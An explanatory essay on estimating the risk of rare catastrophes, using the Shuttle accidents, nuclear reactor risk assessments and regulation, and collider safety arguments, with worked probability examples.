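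If the risk was 1 in 10 by then, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of ten and the managers' by a factor of 10,000. NASA had also been lucky, since the chance of 24 successes in a row at risks of 1 in 12 and then 1 in 10 was about 9%. The rule of three's upper bound of 12% was closer to the retrospective estimate than any figure managers or engineers gave Feynman.

The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, said of the retrospective figures that there had been "no way to know at the time". Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, and found that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would still have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five. It would therefore have put the risk at about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure. By this estimate, a proper assessment would have closed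 most of the gap between the managers' figure and the retrospective one, and hindsight was needed only for the remaining factor of five.

This probably overstates how well the methods of 1986 would have done, because the reconstructed assessment also includes everything else NASA learned over thirty years. But Weatherwax estimated 1 in 35 three years before the accident, and Ullian's count of failed rockets led to a similar figure for the boosters. Both did well without hindsight or an elaborate model because they used the failures of other rockets as evidence about the Shuttle.

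### From Challenger to Columbia

The commission found that NASA had expected its booster contractor to "prove that it was not safe to launch", whereas a strong precautionary principle would require proof that it was safe. After the accident, NASA redesigned the booster joints and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. It stopped launching private satellites, which eased the pressure on its schedule, and set up a safety office at its headquarters. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA did not give that office the direct authority over safety throughout the agency that the commission had recommended.

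The Shuttle did not become steadily safer with experience. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that the large improvements came only after accidents. Benjamin and colleagues reported that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. The risk rose by about 80% in 1998, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external tank and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. In 2001, a senior NASA official testified that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five over the past decade.

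Foam had been coming off the tank since the first flight in 1981, after which NASA had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's heat-resistant tiles. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, yet photographs from 79 missions show foam loss on 65 of them. NASA gradually came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem, as it had done with the cracked turbine blades.

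Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front attachment between the tank and the spacecraft. By the end of 2002, NASA knew of four flights on which this ramp had lost foam. Four safe returns rule out only a risk of disaster above 53% per event. In the fourth case, in October 2002, a piece struck part of a booster. Managers decided not to classify it as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. At the review for that launch, they formally accepted an argument that flying with foam loss was safe.

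Two flights after the October strike, in January 2003, foam from the same ramp made a hole in Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that several practices from before Challenger had returned, including too little concern about unexpected behaviour, silence from safety staff and pressure to keep to the schedule. The Shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Safety funding had risen after accidents and shrunk during periods of success, according to Johnson, so a run of safe flights left NASA with fewer people to look for problems.

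Benjamin and colleagues propose that engineers add a margin to a calculated risk to allow for failures they have missed or underrated, and that the size of the margin depend on the vehicle. They estimate that the early risk of the Soviet Soyuz rockets, which were built very quickly, was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas the factor was about three. The Delta, which engineers developed from an older rocket after replacing its unreliable parts, needed almost no margin. For the Shuttle before Challenger, they found a factor of five. With that margin, a vehicle with a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100 would need a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500.

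## Nuclear reactors: accidents the calculation left out

NASA abandoned numerical risk analysis during Apollo, but US nuclear regulators adopted it in the 1970s because they had hardly any accidents to count. By 1975, US commercial reactors of the main types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. A fleet of 100 reactors could still have a meltdown every eight months, so anyone who wanted to claim a much lower risk had to calculate it.

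The main danger is that the fuel in the reactor's core overheats. Radioactive decay keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core needs cooling even when the reactor is off. Without cooling, the fuel melts and can release large amounts of radioactive material. The main result of a reactor risk assessment is therefore the core-damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

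An official study in 1957 estimated that a very bad accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, polled experts on the probability and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

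### How the calculation works

Probabilistic risk assessment starts with a list of initiating events, the mishaps that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electricity from outside the plant. Analysts estimate how often each one occurs, then draw an event tree, which follows the accident step by step and branches wherever a safety system works or fails. Each path through the tree ends in a safe shutdown or a damaged core.

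Whole safety systems fail too rarely to leave useful statistics, so analysts estimate the probability of each branch with a fault tree, which works backward from a system's failure to its possible causes. An "and" gate means that all the causes must occur together, such as two pumps both failing, while an "or" gate means that any one is enough, such as a valve jamming or an operator leaving it shut. Pumps, valves and operators fail often enough for analysts to estimate their failure rates. Analysts then multiply the probabilities at an "and" gate if the failures are independent, and add them at an "or" gate if the probabilities are small.

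The frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along its path. The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in a damaged core.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and then needs at least one of two pumps to cool the core. Each pump fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million, and this sequence damages the core once in ten million years.

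Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the room they share or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability that both pumps fail is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

This is 51 in a million, about 50 times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a third pump in the same room would barely help. A calculation that assumed independence would still put the probability of losing all three at one in a billion. Moving one of the two pumps to another room might help much more. If that cut the shared fraction from 5% to 1%, the probability of losing both would fall to about 11 in a million.

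If the plant's only other serious accident is a pipe break that occurs once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling fails after one in 200 such breaks, pipe breaks add 5 in a million per year to the core-damage frequency. The pump sequence, including common causes, also adds about 5 in a million, so the total is about 1 in 100,000 per year. An analyst who forgot the pipe break would get half that total and could not find the omission by checking the arithmetic.

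### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first full assessment of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over US reactor regulation that year. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which took about 60 people three years.

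Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. They expected most melts to kill nobody, and put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 people or more at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. The team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, so the melt rate could be from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

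The comparison with meteorites covered only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. The team also conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk.

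The NRC now says in an online history that the summary's tone was more confident than the data justified. In response to strong criticism of the study, the commission appointed a review group of critics, defenders and newcomers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. The group could not tell whether the estimated rate of core melts was too high or too low, but was certain that its uncertainty was "greatly understated".

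Understating the uncertainty matters even if the central estimate is right, because the expected number of accidents depends on the average rate. The figure of 1 in 20,000 was a median, so the team thought the true rate was equally likely to be above or below it. The team mostly used log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale and have a long upper tail. If the true rate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 5 of the median, the average is 1 in 12,400. If the right factor is 20, the median stays at 1 in 20,000 but the average rises to 1 in 3,800.

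The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team had made two estimates of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. If the rods failed independently, each one time in 10,000, the chance was one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affected all three, it was one in a million. The team took the geometric mean, one in a billion. The ordinary average of the two is about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an NRC estimate for the whole shutdown system, which was four to five times the study's figure. The NRC estimate was based on 659 reactor-years of experience, in which a test had found one system inoperable.

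They also doubted that the study had covered all the important accidents. It had not included fire among the important causes, but in March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Someone had violated the rules for keeping those cables apart, so the real plant was more vulnerable than its design. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves and the only water still came from a small pump meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time.

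Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have melted the core. The calculation treated the time at which the last four valves failed as random, but they failed because their shared air supply had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

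Some of the study's errors probably made the risk look too high. It took little account of operators' ability to improvise, as those at Browns Ferry had done, and it often used regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's defence of the study, concluded that its average results were most likely 12 times too high. But it found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study had claimed too much precision.

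One of the reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, partly disagreed. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the meltdown rate was far below the upper limit set by operating experience. That limit was still about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, because the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years by then.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

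On 28 March 1979, six months after the review, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania shut down one of its two reactors. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators, misled by a gauge, thought the system held too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted.

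Fault trees of the time mostly covered operators forgetting a step or leaving a valve in the wrong position, and rarely covered operators turning down a working safety system because they had misunderstood the accident. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made that mistake in 1977, in an accident involving the same kind of valve. They noticed in time, but nobody passed on an effective warning to Three Mile Island.

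The accident also supports part of the study. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these too little attention. Three Mile Island involved all three. The containment building held, the release was small, and the accident had no detectable effect on public health, as the team had predicted for a typical core melt. The team's estimate of less than $1 million in property damage excluded the plant itself, which cost about $1 billion to clean up.

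The accident happened after roughly 400 reactor-years of US operation. If the rate of core melts was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one by then was 2%. At the upper end of the study's range, it was about 10%.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan began outside the plant, when an earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut off its power supply. The diesel generators started as designed, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose owner had prepared for about 6 metres. Twelve of the thirteen generators stopped, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

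If each of the thirteen generators had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve at once would have been less than one in 10^22. But a single flood disabled all twelve, along with batteries and switchboards. The thirteenth generator stood on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater. It supplied the two reactors on that part of the site, and neither melted.

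In 2008 the owner's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. The plant's safety case did not include a tsunami of that size.

### Computed risk and the worldwide record

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The accidents in that time include Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor exploded in 1986. The total depends on whether one also counts the smaller accidents that melted some fuel at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The intervals in the table assume that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate.

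| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, three major accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| World, with the three smaller melts | 6 | 20,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 9,100 to 1 in 1,500 |
| United States, Three Mile Island only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |
| World since Fukushima | 0 | 6,000 | none observed | below 1 in 2,000 |

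The three major accidents destroyed five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Treating these as five independent events would make the interval around that rate too narrow, because three of the cores were destroyed by the same cause.

The study's figure of 1 in 20,000 is within the interval for the major accidents. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one accident on average, and three or more with a probability of 8%. The record suggests that the estimate was too low but does not rule it out. The record is harder to reconcile with the idea that the study overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, if that factor applies to core melts. Excluding Chernobyl still leaves two major accidents, and the chance of two or more at a rate 12 times lower would be only about one in 300.

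Defenders of the calculations object that such totals mix very different machines. Chernobyl's design could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, and it had no full containment building. Regulators also ordered changes after each major accident. Rasmussen's team had made a similar argument in advance. It declined to multiply its melt rate by the 1,000 reactors some people expected by 2000, reasoning that newer plants should be safer.

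That may be right, but we cannot confirm it from the record yet. If the old worldwide rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years had continued after Fukushima, there would have been a 41% chance of no accident since. Designers of some new reactors calculate a core-damage frequency below one in a million per reactor-year. Confirming that from experience would take three million reactor-years, or about 7,500 years with 400 reactors.

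Critics reply that newer calculations still leave out whole classes of failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that risk studies assumed that ageing did no damage and reactor vessels could not fail, and that they underestimated workers' mistakes. Yet ageing materials had killed four workers, and the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had closed because of concern about a reactor vessel made brittle by radiation. In a study published in 1990, NRC analysts reassessed five plants and described types of failure that had been less well recognised in 1975, including leaking pump seals and hidden links between systems. They advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, partly because their analysis left out some events.

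The best argument for the method is that it ranks weaknesses better than it predicts total risk. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves was the largest contributor to melt risk in one of the two reactors it studied, and by 1978 the plants concerned had dealt with it. Whether the true melt rate was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 4,000 mattered little for that purpose. Leaving out an accident does less harm to a ranking than to a total, since the valves still need fixing, but if the missing accident is the worst problem, engineers may spend nothing on it.

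### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers also take precautions that do not depend on the calculated risk. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the cooling water, and in most designs a strong containment building surrounds the whole system. Backup cooling, safety margins and evacuation plans add further protection. This layering of protections is called defence in depth. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* (2026) requires it for new types of reactor licence in order "to compensate for uncertainties" in the safety analysis. For accidents beyond the standard design cases, the analysis must not rely on a single feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust".

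A containment building reduces the risk of a large release even when the calculated risk of a meltdown is wrong. If the building fails in one meltdown out of ten, large releases are ten times rarer than meltdowns, whether the meltdown rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 4,000, and whether or not the analysts anticipated the cause. At Three Mile Island, the building contained most of the radioactive material from an accident that the operators had not understood.

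Containment helps less if the event that melts the core also damages the containment or prevents people from operating it. At Fukushima, the loss of power stopped the cooling, blacked out the instruments and made it much harder to release pressure from the containment. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel then exploded in several reactor buildings. The layers of defence all needed electricity, although they had looked separate. Layers protect against an unknown cause only if they differ in location, power source and design, as the surviving generator did.

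Precautions can also do harm. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardship and disrupted medical care that followed the disaster. Most of those who died were older people, many of whom had been evacuated. No one is known to have died of acute radiation sickness.

### Fixed requirements and risk targets in 2025 and 2026

Most regulators combine fixed requirements with calculated risk. British regulators have numerical targets, but the law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a plant that meets the targets may still have to do more. In November 2025 a taskforce appointed by the British government argued that this system had become too cautious and too expensive. Japan made its fixed requirements stricter after Fukushima. Operators must now protect each plant against the largest tsunami that experts consider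 credible at the site and have mobile equipment for a total loss of power.

In the United States, the rules for existing types of reactor began as fixed design requirements, and the NRC later added risk assessment. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. New rules, called Part 53, followed in March 2026. Applicants can still choose the older rules, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, but those who choose Part 53 must make a systematic assessment of risk central to their application.

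Part 53 keeps some fixed limits. In a design-basis accident, a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. That is about what an average American receives in forty years. For other accidents, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires both defence in depth and a calculated risk that the NRC finds acceptable, so an applicant cannot use a low calculated risk to justify omitting a second layer of protection.

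The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a critique from a group that favours nuclear power, objects that the rules never define "safe enough" and that defence in depth still depends partly on fixed requirements. The first objection seems fair, since applicants need to know what number to aim for. The second is weaker, because if protection depended entirely on the calculated risk, it would not account for accidents the calculation left out.

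In July 2026 the NRC went further and proposed a package of 17 measures, including risk-based alternatives to some long-standing fixed requirements, according to Power Magazine. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

In November the agency also announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and on issues important to safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The change should give the experts more time for unfamiliar reactors, for which calculations are least tested by experience. But someone must first decide which issues are important to safety, and before 1975 few people would have included cable fires.

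## Particle colliders: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Reactor analysts can compare their calculations with a few real accidents. Physicists who argue that a collider won't destroy the planet have no such accidents to study, so they must rely on theory and on what similar collisions have done in nature.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. About ten years later, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, began colliding protons and lead nuclei at much higher energies. Before each machine started, some people feared that it might end life on Earth, and physicists wrote reports explaining why it would not.

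### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

In 1999 a letter to Scientific American raised the possibility of RHIC creating a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collisions might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, his attempt to reassure people seems to have started the strangelet scare.

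Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would also contain many strange quarks. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for danger. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to matter, a collision would have to be able to make one, and it would need a negative charge. A positive strangelet would attract electrons and stay harmlessly in the material where it landed. A negative one would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

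Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

According to general relativity, gravity between particles is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. But some theories with extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is correct, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. The fear is that one would fail to evaporate, settle inside the Earth and slowly absorb it.

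### The cosmic-ray argument

The usual answer to all three fears is that similar collisions have long happened in nature without disaster. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, regularly hit the Earth with more energy than any collider can provide. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to see about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. The equivalent of the LHC's whole programme has therefore already taken place about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10^31 times in the visible universe.

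For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues used a calculation that Piet Hut and Martin Rees published in 1983. About 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for a bubble of decayed vacuum to have reached us by now. RHIC was going to make about 2 × 10^11 collisions, so Jaffe and colleagues put the risk below 2 in 10^36.

One weakness of the comparison with cosmic rays is that the products move at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates flies on at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be almost stationary. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it next hit a nucleus, and a fast black hole without electric charge would pass straight through the Earth, but a slow strangelet or black hole might stay in the Earth.

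In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) addressed this problem for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A few of these collisions are almost head-on and between particles of equal energy, as in a collider. Any slow strangelets they produced would mix with the gas that later forms stars, then convert those stars into strange matter in explosions resembling supernovae. A galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of producing one is less than 1 in 10^19 per collision. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the risk from RHIC would be below 2 in a billion per year.

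They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he pointed out that a bound of 2 in a billion per year allows a probability of up to 63% that the Earth would be destroyed during such a run. He also stressed that the bound is not an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and he thought it was zero if current theory is correct.

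### A formula for argument failure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider reports to make a general point. A risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

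P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, which is the figure in the report. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument has a serious flaw.

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe unlikely and gives it another 1 in 1,000 chance. The two terms are

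0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from a possible flaw in the argument. Refining the calculation to give one in ten billion would therefore lower the total by less than 0.1%, while halving the chance of a flaw would lower it by almost half.

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same distinction for everyday predictions. In the opening example, an election model gives the incumbent more than a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is worthless, and who without the model would call the election a toss-up, should be only about 99.5% confident that the incumbent will win.

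Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can, in general, either raise or lower the estimated risk. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure the reader might consider is higher, so doubt raises the overall estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt about a reported 99.9999% chance of disaster would lower it.

The same reasoning applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which may also be wrong. They calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should take reported risks at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

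### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. When astronomers work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, Newton's law of gravity is the theory. The model consists of the asteroid's position, speed and mass, together with choices such as which planets to include. The calculation turns these into a probability. Each part only needs to be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's law will do here even though general relativity has replaced it. The argument is sound with probability

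P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculation is correct. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation 99% each, the argument has about a 2% chance of failing.

Ord and colleagues take their evidence on calculation errors mainly from hospitals, where people have strong reasons to get simple arithmetic right. In the studies they cite, about 1% to 2% of drugs were given to patients at the wrong dose. They assume that risk analysts do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable. For whole papers, they use retraction rates. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every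 journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

These figures are only a rough guide to error rates in physics. A nurse on a busy ward has minutes to work out a dose, while physicists writing a collider report have months and many critics. On the other hand, journals retract a paper only if someone notices the flaw and considers it serious. Neither figure measures how often an error makes something dangerous appear safe, the kind of error that matters here.

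Ord and colleagues' example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he made before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The collider debate has a closer example. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's claim that current accelerators could not make black holes. His conclusion that RHIC was safe may still have been right even though his argument failed.

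Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that the designers had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, and that these reactions supplied most of the energy.

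That explanation is false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, the Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that modern simulations of the bomb show only a minor contribution from lithium-7. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results using that laboratory's own software. The explanation had seemed plausible because measurements of lithium-7 were poor at the time. One important value rose more than sixfold in the four months after the test. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the predictions had some other weakness, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, but say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

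Castle Bravo is still an example of experts being wrong by a factor of two about a dangerous experiment, but nobody can say with confidence which part of their argument failed. The lithium explanation also looked sound for decades, even in internal Los Alamos documents, until someone redid the calculation.

### Flaws in the case for RHIC

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' derivation of the bound of 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. They say that this would easily overshadow the bound, but the comparison is incomplete because 0.3% is the chance of a flawed argument, not of a catastrophe. The second term of their formula multiplies the 0.3% by the yearly chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and the product exceeds 2 in a billion only if that yearly chance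 is above about 1 in 1.5 million. It may well be that high, but showing this would take a separate argument.

Physicists did find gaps in the derivation. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the bound disappears if strangelets decay but last longer than about a ten-millionth of a second. Strangelets made in space would then decay long before they could reach a star, while one made at RHIC might last long enough to do damage. Their own bounds, based on the survival of the Moon, fail under other assumptions, for instance that only collisions between gold nuclei can make strangelets and that the strangelets always start out at rest relative to the nuclei's centre of mass. At RHIC such a strangelet would be almost stationary, but one made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would start out at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. Jaffe and colleagues found all such assumptions far-fetched,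 and wrote that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They based their case for safety mainly on theory.

Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a more basic flaw (*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, 2005). Physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that cosmic catastrophes are rare, but observers can only live on a planet that has survived, however common catastrophes are. If vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, hardly any regions would last long enough for intelligent life to evolve, but the inhabitants of those few would look back on billions of quiet years, just as we do. This is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from survivors without allowing for the cases that did not survive.

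The objection is most serious for vacuum decay. No one could see a bubble expanding at the speed of light before it destroyed them, so our own existence is the only evidence against earlier bubbles, and the bound of 2 in 10^36 loses its basis. The objection is weaker for strangelets and black holes, because we could survive the destruction of a distant star and observe it. Dar and colleagues base their bound on supernova rates in whole galaxies, so it largely avoids the problem.

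Tegmark and Bostrom based a new bound on when the Earth formed, which was about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached their region. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in 1.1 billion years. Using the RHIC report's estimate that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as an accelerator is, they put the risk from accelerators below one in 10^12 per year.

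This repair had problems too. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply to the version published in Nature, pointed out that an asteroid or a black hole cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence of how often such dangers occur. The argument works only for something like vacuum decay, which could ruin a region before its planets form. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent among others for finding loopholes, and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected that on the RHIC report's most cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 is only 10. The bound would then be one in 10^10 per year, 100 times weaker than the one Ord and colleagues quote.

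### Several arguments instead of one

No safety argument is certain to be right, but a second argument can cover some of the cases in which the first is wrong. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) provides such a second argument for the LHC. It starts from the standard view that microscopic black holes evaporate, as Hawking found. Several different derivations support this result, as does a more general principle of quantum mechanics. If particles can combine to make a black hole, the black hole should be able to decay into particles again, in this case within about 10^−27 seconds.

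They then supposed that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do. Matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way, so charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or, if heavier, the Sun, and both have survived for billions of years.

This leaves black holes that are stable but somehow lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast one could grow, which depends on how far the strong extra-dimensional gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. White dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, can stop even fast, uncharged black holes. If the strong gravity reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, but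 astronomers see some that are more than a billion years old. Since the two ranges overlap, any reach that would endanger the Earth would also have endangered the white dwarfs. Where they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a white dwarf.

Suppose each of the three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But if 1% of each argument's failures come from a mistake that ruins all three, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. Arguments are independent only if a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely, which usually requires different theories, data and people.

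The arguments about evaporation and charge are linked, which helps the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge through quantum effects much like those that make it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, in which case the black holes would stay charged and stop in the Earth or the Sun. The white dwarf argument relies mostly on how gravity and matter behave at larger distances, which physicists have tested well. It also avoids survivorship bias, since the destruction of white dwarfs would not have stopped anyone from observing it.

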